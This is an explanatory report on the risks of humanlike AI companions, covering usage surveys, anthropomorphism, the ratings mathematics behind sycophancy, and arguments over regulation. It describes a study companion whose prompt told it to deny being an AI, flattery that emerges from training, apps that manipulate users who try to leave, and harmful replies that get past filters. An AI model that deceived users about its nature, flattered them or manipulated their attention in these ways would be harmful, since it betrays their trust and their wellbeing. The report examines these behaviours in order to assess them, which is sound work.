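# Safety risks of widely deployed humanlike AI companions

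## What humanlike AI companions are and how widely they are used

An AI companion is an AI system that a company designs, or a person uses, for a continuing personal relationship, such as a friend, confidant or romantic partner. Most are chatbots that converse in writing or speech. Some have an animated face, and a few have a body. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) define AI companions only by their design, as conversational systems made for sustained social and emotional interaction and not only for answering questions or finishing tasks. This definition fits the two apps whose users they studied, but it leaves out the many people who have formed such relationships with products not built for this purpose, so a definition must also cover how people use a system.

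### Apps, assistants and bodies

Dedicated apps are the easiest kind of AI companion to recognise. Replika gives each user a single character that persists from one day to the next. Character.AI offers a catalogue of characters, many of them written by other users. Xiaoice, which Microsoft launched in China in 2014, is older than both. Each relies on a *persona*, a character that the model is instructed or trained to play.

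People have also developed companion-like relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which are not designed as companions, according to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* (2026). The companies behind these assistants say such use is rare. A newsletter essay, *Humanity as a Service*, describes a Reddit user who announced her engagement to "Kasper", xAI's general-purpose assistant Grok, after five months of dating.

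Some AI companions have bodies, including toys with a chatbot inside and humanoid robots. Engineers have a practical reason to copy the human form, since homes and tools suit human bodies, but a face and limbs also suggest empathy and companionship, as Live Science's *Why the rise of humanoid robots could make us less comfortable* points out. Some firms want robots that look more human. *Human looking robots are a bad idea*, a post on the forum LessWrong, names Droid-up and Clone Robotics as companies trying to put chatbots into bodies that look like people.

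The definition has to account for tools that people come to use as companions. An accountant might open ChatGPT for her spreadsheets, describe a quarrel with her sister one evening, and within a few months be telling it things she tells nobody else. It is still a work tool by design, but it became her companion roughly when she began returning to confide in it.

Newsday reported in 2026 that many Americans confide private feelings to AI assistants marketed mainly as productivity tools. The report drew on *The Rise of AI Companions* (Rainie and Husser, 2026), an Elon University survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI for entertainment or for personal and emotional purposes. When asked to describe their relationship with AI, 45% of respondents chose "just a tool", 38% chose mostly a tool with some friendly conversation, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. When asked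 directly whether they considered AI a friend, 31% said yes and another 15% said it was more complicated than that, according to the survey's summary report (Imagining the Digital Future Center, *The Rise of AI Companions*, 2026).

These labels are too unstable to base a definition on. One respondent described AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings but said there was no relationship in it. Nguyen and colleagues allow for such users, who rely on a system for comfort without seeing it as a partner. It seems better to define companions by how people use them. Someone who repeatedly returns to confide in a system is using it as a confidant, whatever they call it. Whether that reliance does harm is a separate question. Defining companions by use blurs the category's boundary, because the same product can be a companion for one customer and a tool for another, and its maker cannot tell which from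 the product alone.

### Humanlike design, anthropomorphism and the ELIZA effect

People often use the word "anthropomorphic" both for a machine with a human voice and for a user who thinks the machine cares. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes humanlike design from anthropomorphism. In humanlike design, a maker gives a system cues such as a name, a voice, a face, first-person speech or talk of feelings. In anthropomorphism, an observer attributes human qualities to a system, whether or not it has them.

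Humanlike design and the tendency to see a product as human can each occur without the other. People name their cars and dress up their robot vacuum cleaners, as the roboticist Julie Adams told The Washington Times (2025), even when the manufacturer has not given the product a personality. In an experiment by Heider and Simmel, viewers watched triangles and circles move about a screen and saw pursuit, fear and escape. Yet many people chat with a fluent, friendly assistant and still regard it as a search engine. Some of the human likeness in AI companions also comes from users. In the Elon survey, 19% had given their chatbot a name and 16% had given it a gender.

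The best-known case of anthropomorphism in computing involved ELIZA, a program that MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA matched patterns in a typed sentence and turned them into a reply, often a question of the kind a psychotherapist might ask. It had no model of what the words meant, but some users still believed it understood what they typed. People now use the term *ELIZA effect* for reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its workings justify.

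How far this applies to current systems is disputed. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of a speaker fades quickly with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and they consider this a real difference between the two. Freire and colleagues reply that models can lose accuracy over long exchanges, and that even unbroken consistency would not show that the user's attributions are right, because a better performance could strengthen the ELIZA effect. They do not conclude that every psychological description of an AI system is mistaken, but they want the evidence assessed separately for each capacity.

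Their second reply matters more for companions because it means that a user's impression is weak evidence in either direction. In the Elon survey, 43% agreed that AI understands them as a person and 36% that it cares about their well-being. These figures measure anthropomorphism, not what the systems can do. Freire and colleagues suggest that users may respond to a computer as if it had a mind even when they are fully aware that it is a computer.

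### How a text companion works

For decades after ELIZA, companions followed scripts or retrieved stock replies, which made them repetitive but predictable. Large language models removed the repetition and adapted replies to each person, so conversations could run for months on any subject. Character.AI and ChatGPT, which use these models, both reached the public in 2022.

*Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) describes in unusual detail how one humanlike AI companion works. The researchers built the companion, named "Day", and had 22 adults chat with it for about a month.

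1. *A language model.* A developer trains a program on a vast body of text to predict what comes next. It writes by making that prediction over and over. In this raw state it will continue any kind of text and has no settled character.

2. *Training on human ratings.* The developer then has people compare the model's replies and adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. The usual name is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Earlier reinforcement learning of this sort, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe it, taught models to follow instructions and hold natural conversations. A companion maker can buy a model with this step already done. Yun and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, from the AI company Anthropic.

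3. *Persona instructions.* Along with every message from the user, the software sends the model a hidden text, the system prompt. Day's prompt told the model to keep a consistent character, write casually like a friend, refer back to earlier chats and show curiosity about the participant's life. It also told the model to present itself as human. When one participant asked how an AI could eat pizza, the reply was a flat denial that it was an AI, followed by the claim to be simply "your friend".

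4. *Stored memory.* The model itself keeps nothing from one session to the next, so other software has to. At the start of each session a second model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, took 30 to 40 seconds to process the whole chat history. It produced an updated profile of the user, notes on how to talk to them, snippets from past conversations and goals for the session. All this went into the prompt. A companion that "remembers" a sister's wedding is, in a design like this, a model with a line about the wedding pasted above the conversation.

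5. *Voice or avatar.* In the simplest arrangement one program turns speech into text, the model writes a reply, and another program reads it aloud, perhaps through an animated face. Text still dominates. In the Elon survey 67% mostly typed, 12% mostly spoke, and 20% did both about equally.

Yun and colleagues separate Day's persona, which governs how it responds, from its *strategy*, which governs what it should try to get out of the conversation. One strategy was to keep digging into a subject even when the participant deflected, and another was to "get bored" and change the topic. Before participants knew about these strategies, they read the digging as pushiness and the topic changes as "a mind of its own". When the researchers revealed the prompts, some participants felt more in control, while others no longer found Day charming.

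The prompt specified casual language and curiosity. The language model also took turns smoothly, gave fitting emotional responses and mirrored each participant's writing style, without being prompted to. Deleting the persona will therefore remove only part of the humanlike design.

### How ratings can produce sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. A model can be sycophantic without anyone asking it to be. Nguyen and colleagues note in passing that RLHF can create incentives to shape what users believe, and the method's standard mathematics shows how a related incentive to agree with users could arise.

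Raters see two replies to the same message, A and B, and pick one. From many such choices a second program, the reward model, learns a score *r* for each reply, fitted so that

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The developer then adjusts the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The ideal solution multiplies each reply's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the reply's score and β is the weight of the penalty, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

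A slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model, even when every rating is honest. In a hypothetical example, raters pick the more agreeable of two otherwise equal replies 55% of the time. The gap in score is then ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β at 0.1, if the two replies were equally likely before training, the odds afterward are about 7.4 to 1 in favor of the agreeable one, so it appears 88% of the time.

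How much ratings encourage flattery depends on who does the rating and what instructions they have. If a developer tells raters to mark flattery down, training on their ratings discourages it. Flattery seems especially hard to prevent in companions, because people seeking comfort have reason to prefer replies that take their side, and a persona written to be affectionate also favors such replies. In the Elon survey, 35% of users said their chatbot sometimes agrees with them too much. This figure reflects users' impressions and doesn't measure any model's behavior, but it comes from people who generally like the product.

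### How many people use them

Nguyen and colleagues cite US figures from two surveys by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, that asked different questions. Among adults, 4% use chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Among teenagers, 16% use them for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 49% use chatbots. Of those users, 8% said they "ever use" them for companionship and 20% for emotional support or advice, which is 4% and 10% of all adults. The "ever use" wording doesn't distinguish people who confide in a chatbot every night from those who experiment occasionally, and "support or advice" is broad enough to include a single question about a difficult boss. Use for companionship falls from 7% of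 adults under 30 to 1% of those aged 65 and over, and use for emotional support falls from 20% to 2%, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*.

The teenage figures are older. They come from *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 in September and October 2025. The survey asked whether they had ever used a chatbot in these ways, so Nguyen and colleagues slightly overstate the results by saying that teenagers "use" chatbots for them. Casual conversation is also a much broader category than companionship, so the 16% for teenagers and the 4% for adults do not show that teenagers are four times as likely to have a companion.

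In May 2026, the Elon survey classified 27% of adult internet users as "AI companion users", far more than Pew's 4%. It counted anyone who had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. Entertainment was the most common, at 66% of the group, while only 20% had used AI when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. Those last two groups are about 5% and 2% of adult internet users, which is close to Pew's figure, so the gap between the polls comes mostly from how they define companion use.

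Other surveys give a wider range of estimates. Axios cites research by Walter Pasquarelli in which nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 in the US and UK reported some experience of using chatbots for companionship. Under 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond, the highest share in any age group. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports a survey of 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 by researchers at the Wheatley Institute and the Institute for Family Studies. It found that 15% of those who were dating, engaged or married regularly chat with a simulated romantic partner. This is hard to reconcile with Pew's finding that 7% of under-30s ever use a chatbot for companionship, unless many people don't consider romantic chat companionship. Pew's figure roughly agrees with the Elon numbers and is the safer one to use.

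| Survey | People asked | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for companionship | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| McClain and colleagues | US teenagers aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Have ever used chatbots for casual conversation | 16% |
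| McClain and colleagues | US teenagers aged 13–17, autumn 2025 | Have ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Rainie and Husser | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Used AI for any of seven purposes, including entertainment, in six months | 27% |
| Utah Policy | US adults aged 18–30 in relationships | Regularly chat with a simulated romantic partner | 15% |

Most of this use seems to happen on general assistants. When Rainie and Husser asked people which chatbot they used most, 54% named ChatGPT, 27% Gemini and 1% Character.AI. Pew similarly found that 44% of adults used ChatGPT and 3% used Character.AI. Both polls covered only adults' use of chatbots, so they don't measure which chatbots teenagers prefer or how many people use talking toys and robots.

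Companies also publish figures, but they have an interest in the results. Replika has reported that 60% of its paying users describe the relationship as romantic, according to The Washington Times. Paying users are presumably the most attached, and the percentage doesn't tell us how many of them there are. Makers of general assistants, who call companion use rare, have the opposite interest. They may well be right that it makes up a small share of conversations, but 4% of American adults is still roughly ten million people.

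### Three worries

Writers who object to producing humanlike companions for a mass market have three main worries. Companions may malfunction and behave in ways that neither their makers nor their users intended. Criminals and armed forces may build or hijack companions to injure the people who trust them. People may also come to depend on companions that do not depend on them, sold by companies that can do without any one customer.

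## The argument against mass-producing humanlike companions

Malfunction, misuse and one-sided dependence are separate dangers, but people who warn of them often start from the same scenario, in which a company has sold a machine to millions and someone trusts it as though it were a person. The general argument has four premises.

1. People give humanlike systems a trust that evolved for dealing with other people.
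2. These systems lack what makes such trust reasonable between people, for instance reciprocity and a reputation to protect.
3. Their makers profit from users' attention and spending.
4. Mass production multiplies rare failures and can make many of them happen at once.

Critics conclude that mass-producing humanlike companions will do serious harm and that governments should ban or restrict it. They argue that misplaced trust leaves users open to exploitation, that companies can profit from exploiting them, and that the number of people harmed depends on how widely companions are used. These premises don't address benefits, so the argument must also assume that the harm outweighs whatever good companions do. Defenders of companions mostly dispute that assumption.

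### Trust that evolved for people

In a 2023 essay in The Atlantic, the philosopher Daniel Dennett warned of "counterfeit people", AI systems that pass for human. The political theorist Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, quotes him as writing that our inclination to treat anything that talks sensibly as a person is "almost impossible to resist, even for experts". Dennett called this habit the *intentional stance*, which means predicting and explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, as when a chess player says the computer wants to trade queens. Schliesser adds that in daily life people tend to go further and treat whatever they describe this way as a person.

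The LessWrong post against human-looking robots offers an evolutionary explanation. When people meet, they unconsciously size each other up, lower their guard with anyone who seems trustworthy, and help without asking for anything back. But they often get something back, because the other person has the same dispositions. A robot with a human face can trigger this response even though it lacks the dispositions that made the response worthwhile.

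Experiments support a more modest version. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes studies from 1994 in which people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, although they knew they were machines. People place more emotional trust in voice assistants with realistic voices than in those with synthetic ones. Participants who were made more aware of being lonely saw a vaguely humanoid robot as markedly more human.

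Akbulut and colleagues are concerned about *affect-based trust*, which grows out of a feeling of closeness to a system and is a poor guide to how well it works. Users who feel this trust report telling the system things they would normally tell only a close friend, partner or relative. Akbulut and colleagues do not object to trust that matches what a system can do.

However, the tendency to see humanlike machines as persons is less automatic than "almost impossible to resist" suggests. Schliesser points out that people have regularly treated other people and animals as things, so the tendency can fail even where it should succeed. Later research reviewed by Akbulut and colleagues finds that people adjust how sociably they treat a machine to the cues it gives, rather than applying the same social script they use with people to every machine. Human likeness can also reduce trust. Many people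 recoil from robots that look almost human, and humanlike robots in healthcare can make patients ashamed and reluctant to share important information.

Schliesser answers his own point by arguing that companies imitate natural selection when they choose which cues to build in, because the faces and voices that customers like spread and the ones that repel them soon leave the market. The trust premise therefore only has to hold for a fair number of people using products that companies have refined to elicit trust, and there is good evidence that it does.

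In the comments on Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, one reader asks what Dennett could say to someone who finds it useful to treat counterfeit people as if they were real, since usefulness was his own test for the intentional stance. Others reply that he never equated having beliefs with being a person. This seems right. A user can sensibly say that her companion wants to change the subject, because that predicts what it will write next, but it doesn't follow that the companion would keep her secret out of loyalty.

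### What the trust lacks

A friend who betrays a confidence may lose the friendship, and mutual acquaintances will hear of it. Both friends also have needs, so each has something to give and something to lose. An AI companion has none of this at stake. The LessWrong post compares human-looking robots to psychopaths, who can be likeable and persuasive without the inhibitions that others assume they have. The comparison is unfair in one respect, since a psychopath pursues his own interests and a companion may have none, but it does illustrate how something can show the outward signs of trustworthiness without being trustworthy.

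Mahari and Pataranutaporn (2024), researchers at the MIT Media Lab, consider how the lack of reciprocity affects users. In *We need to prepare for ‘addictive intelligence’*, they argue that an AI has no preferences of its own and reflects back whatever the user hopes to find. Their research found that people who believe or want an AI to have caring motives use language that draws caring replies from it, which the researchers call an echo chamber of affection. They fear that people who get used to taking without giving will lose the ability to deal with others who have desires of their own. Their term for this is "digital attachment disorder", which is not a medical diagnosis.

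Some users do try to care for a companion, though it can't benefit from their care. Akbulut and colleagues describe people who come to feel responsible for a companion's supposed well-being, feel guilty when they neglect it, and may develop a compulsion to check on it. Their catalogue of humanlike features includes lines such as "I feel lonely when you're not around", which prompt users to meet a need the companion doesn't have.

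In *In Defense of Chatbot Romance*, Sotala (2023) argues that a chatbot's lack of real understanding doesn't matter much. He discloses that he works for a company that makes coaching chatbots, though not ones he expects anyone to fall in love with. In his view, much of the value of being listened to comes from putting one's thoughts into words. Good listeners say little, repeat things back and ask the occasional question, and people who keep a journal get some of the same benefit without a listener. He also cites Internal Family Systems, a therapy that some people practise alone, in which they imagine giving a younger version of themselves the understanding they once lacked. He asks why, if these methods work, it should matter that a chatbot doesn't understand.

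The comparison to a journal is persuasive for comfort but less so for advice, because a journal doesn't recommend anything. One reader of Sotala's essay objected that partners also advise each other, on whether to buy a house or take a job, and that anyone would feel betrayed to learn that advertisers had determined a partner's answers. A person who vents about her boss for an hour and then asks whether to resign has moved from a use that doesn't need reciprocity to one that does, and nothing in the conversation marks the change.

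The reputation of a companion's maker gives users only limited protection. A company with hundreds of millions of customers has more to lose from a scandal than any friend has, but reputation protects people only where others can observe the conduct, and conversations with a companion are private and differ from user to user. Newspapers and courts will probably find the worst transcripts. They are much less likely to notice a slight, steady bias towards keeping people talking, which no single transcript would reveal.

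### What makers earn from

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that calls for urgent regulation of AI romance states most bluntly the premise that companies selling romantic companions profit by keeping users in the relationship and subscribing for as long as possible. It argues that a company that gently pushed its customers towards human partners would lose them, and less scrupulous competitors would take its place. Mahari and Pataranutaporn expect companion makers to adopt the "dark patterns" of internet platforms, which are design choices that maximise use. One example is the manipulative replies some companion apps give when users say goodbye.

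Publishers and television channels also make money from attention, and few people want to ban novels. Mahari and Pataranutaporn answer that human effort limits the supply in all these older media, including TikTok, whereas a generative system can produce endless material and fit it to one person. This gives companions a stronger hold on attention, but whether it makes them more harmful depends on how much holding someone's attention conflicts with doing them good. The profit motive alone isn't enough to show that.

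How a company charges also affects its incentives. Under a flat monthly fee, a customer who talks for ten hours brings in no more than one who talks for ten minutes, and costs more to serve. The company gains from attachment only because attached customers are slower to cancel. A company funded by advertising earns more the longer its customers talk.

OpenAI, whose ChatGPT appears to host much of the companion use in the United States, has mixed incentives. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that business clients provide 40% of its revenue and that the company expects 50% by the end of the year. This weakens the incentive to make ChatGPT lovable, since business clients such as law firms do not pay for that. But the same report puts paying subscribers at just over 50 million, roughly 5% of weekly users, and most of the rest bring in revenue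 only if they see advertisements. OpenAI began testing advertisements in February 2026, and by May about 17% of daily users had seen one, according to Sensor Tower figures in VnEconomy's *Lần đầu tiên thị phần ChatGPT giảm xuống dưới 50%*. Dedicated companion apps do not have comparable revenue from business clients.

Liability, however, gives companies a financial reason to discourage excessive use. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and to limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram, to settle claims that it had designed the platforms to addict children. OpenAI now shows teenagers reminders to take a break, and says that users paused or stopped within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a reminder appeared. Without a comparison group, this is weak evidence that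 the reminders work, because some of those conversations were about to end anyway.

The profit premise is true of many companion businesses today, but legislators can change that. Mahari and Pataranutaporn suggest a tax on engagement, which would make long sessions less profitable and could pay for parks and art centres where people meet.

### Rare failures in large numbers

Dennett considered counterfeit people more dangerous than nuclear bombs in one respect, their ability to reproduce. Akbulut and colleagues expect the harms they list to become more likely as AI systems spread through daily life. The Effective Altruism Forum essay compares AI partners to social media, whose effects on young people, it says, became apparent only about ten years after mass adoption. Its author sees about a 75% chance that unregulated AI partners will do damage on a similar scale, and doubts that a government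 could shut down a service once millions of people were in love with it.

Behind these warnings are two statistical points. Suppose that a million people each have a companion, and that in any week each companion has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving its user a dangerous reply. On average ten users a week will receive one. If the failures are independent, the weekly number stays close to ten, with a standard deviation of about three. Companions that run on the same model, however, share its faults. Where *N* is the number of companions, *p* the chance of failure and *ρ* the correlation between failures in any two of them, the variance of the weekly total is

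*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

A correlation of only 0.001 raises the standard deviation from about 3 to about 100. The average is still ten, so most weeks are quieter than before and a few are much worse. A crisis service can staff for ten extra callers a week, but not for several hundred on the same night.

Real figures exist for attachment, though not for dangerous failures. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users send messages that suggest potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, as reported in Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025). Applied to 1.2 billion weekly users, that share gives

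0.0015 × 1,200,000,000 = 1,800,000 people.

The two numbers come from different dates. ChatGPT was still only approaching 1 billion weekly users in July 2026, according to PYMNTS, which would make the total about 1.5 million. Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* allows an estimate closer in time to the 0.15%. It equates 0.07% of users, the share showing signs of psychosis or mania, with 490,000 people. That implies 700 million users, and 0.15% of them, about 1.05 million, would show heightened attachment. The larger totals assume that the share has stayed the same even though the product and its audience have changed.

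A newer estimate of the share of users who are attached would settle this, but the most recent usage figures measure time. OpenAI's first report on teenagers, from October 7, 2026, says they average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and fewer than 2% chat for more than three hours without a break. Time spent doesn't show attachment, since a teenager can spend three hours on chemistry revision and an adult can be deeply attached on ten minutes a day.

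Even with perfect dates, 1.8 million would not be a count of injured people, because attachment isn't injury. The estimate also depends on sorting messages correctly when signs of attachment are very rare. If the method wrongly flagged just 0.1% of ordinary users, those errors would make up about two-thirds of the 0.15%. If it missed people who hide their feelings, the true figure would be higher. The calculation does show that a seemingly negligible share of users can still be as many people as live in a city.

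Mass deployment also lets a company improve a companion's behaviour for all its users at once, which nobody could do with several hundred million human friends. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to the default model, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts. By OpenAI's own measure, the update reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65–80%. A bad update can spread the same way, but a company can weaken the correlation by releasing each change to a small share of users first. In the example above, a fault that would have reached a million people would reach 10,000 if the company stopped the release at 1% of users.

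### When the alternative is no company

Sotala compares AI companions with what some users actually have, rather than with a good human relationship, as critics often do. Some users have given up on dating after years of bad luck, and others keep ending up with abusive partners. A chatbot romance may be worse than a good marriage but still better than either situation. A developer of companion software, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the point to China. By his figures, a skewed sex ratio there leaves 30 to 60 million men with no prospect of a partner. He argues that their alternatives are endless scrolling, alcohol or nothing, and that telling them to try harder doesn't help because there are too few women.

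Sotala doesn't accept that companions keep people from looking for human partners. Loneliness can make people too hopeless to try, or so desperate that they put others off. He likens emotional needs to hunger, because someone who has eaten can wait for the next meal and think about other things. On this view, the obsession new users report is more like the infatuation at the start of a relationship than addiction, and it should fade. He expects companions to end up in a category of their own, like pets or the characters novelists talk to in their heads, which people love without giving up on marriage.

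He quotes Scott, a married man, as evidence that a companion can help a human relationship. Scott said that the devotion of his chatbot "Sarina" made him want to treat his wife the same way and had kept his family together. According to the essay calling for regulation, however, this is one anecdote about an unusual couple. They had a son, and Scott had stayed through eight years of his wife's depression and drinking before he considered divorce. A single 20-year-old has no such reason to return to human company.

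The dispute turns on the mix of users. Let *q* be the share who would otherwise have had nobody and who each gain *b* from a companion. The rest would have found human company, and each loses *c* by not finding it. The average effect is

*qb* − (1 − *q*)*c*,

which is positive when *q* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). If missing out on a human relationship is three times as bad as the companion's comfort is good, companions do more good than harm only if over 75% of users had no other prospect. Nobody knows *q*, and trials of companions and loneliness, which usually last weeks, can say little about whether someone would have met a partner at 30.

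The Effective Altruism Forum essay shows why *q* is hard to estimate. It describes a young man who can't find a girlfriend, perhaps because of acne or a bad first experience, and starts a relationship with an AI companion. A year later he feels he is missing out and leaves her, but real women seem distant and dull by comparison. After several failed years he goes back to the AI, which has improved in the meantime. At 19 he looks the same as someone with no prospects, so neither he nor the company could have known that his trouble would have passed.

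The effects of companions may also change as the technology improves. A commenter on *In Defense of Chatbot Romance* points out that whether such romances were healthy in 2023 is a different question from whether they will be in 2030, when companions will be more intelligent and have live video and voices. If companions lead many people to stop looking for partners, those who still want one will have fewer to choose from, which makes a companion look like the best available option. Akbulut and colleagues similarly suggest that people may come to prefer AI company for its convenience, rather than only fall back on it, but they call the wider social harms they describe hypothetical.

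Even where the alternative really is nobody, this defence justifies letting lonely people have companions, but not companions that plead with them not to log off, since the comfort of being heard at 2 a.m. doesn't depend on that. Mahari and Pataranutaporn add that someone whose only other option is nothing may not be able to give meaningful consent to the terms.

### Who should decide

The essay calling for regulation proposes barring AI romance companies from taking on new users under 30, except for people with a psychotherapist's recommendation and those with a clinical condition that could endanger a human partner. A commenter replied that this would deny millions of people the basic freedom to choose what they talk to, based on a guess. The commenter argued that people generally have good intuitions about their own psychology and that the rule would deprive some of them of real happiness.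 The commenter proposed an experiment in which one group may use any AI partner and another may use none, and guessed that it would cost between $500,000 and $2 million, far less than the damage from a mistaken ban.

The author replied that companies should have to prove their products safe, as drug makers do, and that banning the sale of companions restricts freedom no more than banning the sale of heroin. The commenter thought this was a bad comparison, because heroin acts directly on the brain, while anyone can ignore or disbelieve words.

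The dispute over liberty depends on how easily people can resist trusting a companion. The case for overriding their choices is weak if they can easily disregard what it tells them, but "just ignore it" is poor advice if Dennett was right that the response is almost impossible to resist. The evidence so far falls in between, which suggests protecting the users who find it hardest to resist and leaving other adults alone. The proposed experiment is sensible, but comparing people with and without companions would miss harm that affects both groups. For example, AI partners could reduce the number of people looking for human ones, which would also hurt people without companions.

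Protecting only vulnerable users poses its own risk to privacy. Mahari and Pataranutaporn, who accept that whom or what we love is none of the government's business, suggest a rule that would let a companion become more charming or flirtatious if the user wishes, as long as the user shows no signs of isolation or addiction. Somebody would then have to monitor the user's state of mind, and they concede that this must be done accurately and without invading privacy. Schliesser had already warned that a government trying to stop people from treating the wrong systems as persons could end up building a surveillance society.

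### Three companions compared

How much of the argument holds depends on the product. The table shows how it applies to a robot that nobody can tell from a person, a plainly mechanical robot with a warm voice, and a text-only companion.

| Premise | Robot indistinguishable from a person | Mechanical robot with a warm voice | Text-only friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved trust | Strongest, and extends to strangers | Holds through the voice | Holds through language |
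| Missing reciprocity and reputation | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Profit from attention | Depends on the charges after purchase | Depends on the charges after purchase | Strong with subscriptions or advertising |
| Scale | Weak while such robots are rare | Grows with sales, and faster with a shared model | Strongest |

The LessWrong post calls for an outright ban on robots that are indistinguishable from humans. People should be able to tell at once that they are dealing with a machine, without having to ask or look for a mark on its neck. The post claims that such a ban has no downsides, although it lists several uses that a ban would rule out or make harder, such as standing in for someone who has died or acting in a theatre. The reasons for a ban are still strong. Schliesser took some comfort in knowing that marriages and many other dealings still require people to turn up in person, and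 a robot that can pass for a person would remove that safeguard.

The ban does not address the harms of companionship, though. Someone who buys a humanlike robot knows what it is, so the people it deceives are others who meet it, such as neighbours, bank clerks and strangers in the street. The owner is at risk because people can respond socially to a machine even when they know what it is, as they did in the 1994 experiments, and labelling the machine does not prevent this. According to the post, a criminal could also swap a familiar robot for an identical-looking one and inherit the owner's trust. This danger is real, but it applies equally to identical robots that don't look human.

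A mechanical-looking robot with a warm voice would pass the test, yet most of the argument still applies to it. People already get attached to voice assistants housed in plain cylinders. Akbulut and colleagues cite research in which users who felt close to their voice assistant were reluctant to exchange it for an equally capable one. The robot is less of a worry if its owner pays once and it runs on its own hardware, because the maker then earns nothing from long conversations and can't change every unit overnight. If it needs a subscription and runs on the maker's servers, looking mechanical does little to protect its owner.

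The argument as a whole is strongest for text-only companions, which have no face, voice or body. Language by itself is a humanlike cue, and people fell in love by letter long before there were computers. Each additional copy costs little, millions of people can share one model, and the maker can charge for access or sell advertisements. Dennett's remedy would do little here. He wanted to outlaw making or passing on counterfeit people, and proposed a digital watermark, modelled on the pattern that protects banknotes, that would trigger a warning on the user's device. That would catch a persona like Day, which told its user that it was not an AI, but users can also come to depend on a companion that openly calls itself an AI and is therefore not counterfeit.

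## Unpredictable behaviour

Knowing that a companion is an AI doesn't tell a user what it will write next. When critics call companions unpredictable, they may have any of four problems in mind:

- *Random variation.* The same message can get a different reply each time, because chance plays a part in picking the words.
- *Untested behaviour.* A user brings up a situation that the maker never tried before release.
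- *Drift.* The companion's replies change in character as a conversation goes on.
- *Change after an update.* The maker alters the model or its instructions, and a familiar companion behaves differently overnight.

One bad reply can have several of these causes. For example, a model's behaviour may drift in a conversation longer than any its developer tested. The causes are still worth separating because they need different remedies. A filter that catches rare, bizarre replies does little about an update that makes most replies slightly worse.

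### Random variation between replies

A language model builds a reply one *token* at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible token a score, *z*. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

probability of token *i* = e^(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ e^(*zⱼ*/*T*),

where the sum runs over all tokens. *T* is a setting called the temperature, and lowering it makes unlikely tokens rarer. If a harmless word scores 5 points more than a harmful one, the model is about 148 times as likely to write the harmless word at a temperature of 1, and about 22,000 times as likely at 0.5.

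A very low temperature makes a companion's replies repetitive, so companion makers have a reason to avoid it. A low temperature also doesn't guarantee safety. If the persona or the training has made a harmful reply the most likely one, the companion will give it almost every time.

Even very rare failures add up over a year. Suppose that one reply in 100,000 is dangerous and that a user receives 50 replies a day, or 18,250 a year. If each reply is independent of the others, the chance of at least one dangerous reply in the year is

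1 − (1 − 0.00001)^18,250 ≈ 0.17.

That is 17% for one person, or about 167,000 people among a million who use the companion this heavily.

The assumption that dangerous replies occur independently of each other fails for a user in crisis. The risk of a dangerous reply depends on what the user has just written, and someone in crisis sends one risky message after another. The model also responds to the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies, so going along with a dangerous idea once can make it more likely to do so again.

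Suppose instead that one reply in 1,000 goes to someone in crisis, that 1 in 100 of those replies is dangerous, and that all other replies are safe. The overall rate is still one in 100,000, so a company that looks only at the average would see no difference from the earlier example. But a person in crisis who receives 50 replies in one evening has about a 40% chance of receiving a dangerous one. Fewer than 17% of all users would receive a dangerous reply in a year, because the failures cluster among the same people, and those people receive them when they are most likely to act on them.

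The usual protection against freak replies is a classifier, a second program that checks each reply before the user sees it. If it caught 90% of the dangerous replies in the original example, the yearly chance would fall from 17% to about 2%. ChatGPT has such a filter, but OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some content got through because the classifier rated it as less serious than it was. Wording that gets past the filter once will probably get past it again, so these misses are not independent.

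### What Replika users shared

For *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected 35,390 conversation excerpts that 10,149 users of the AI companion Replika had posted on Reddit between March 2017 and March 2023, mostly as screenshots. They classified 10,371 of the excerpts as containing harmful behaviour by the bot.

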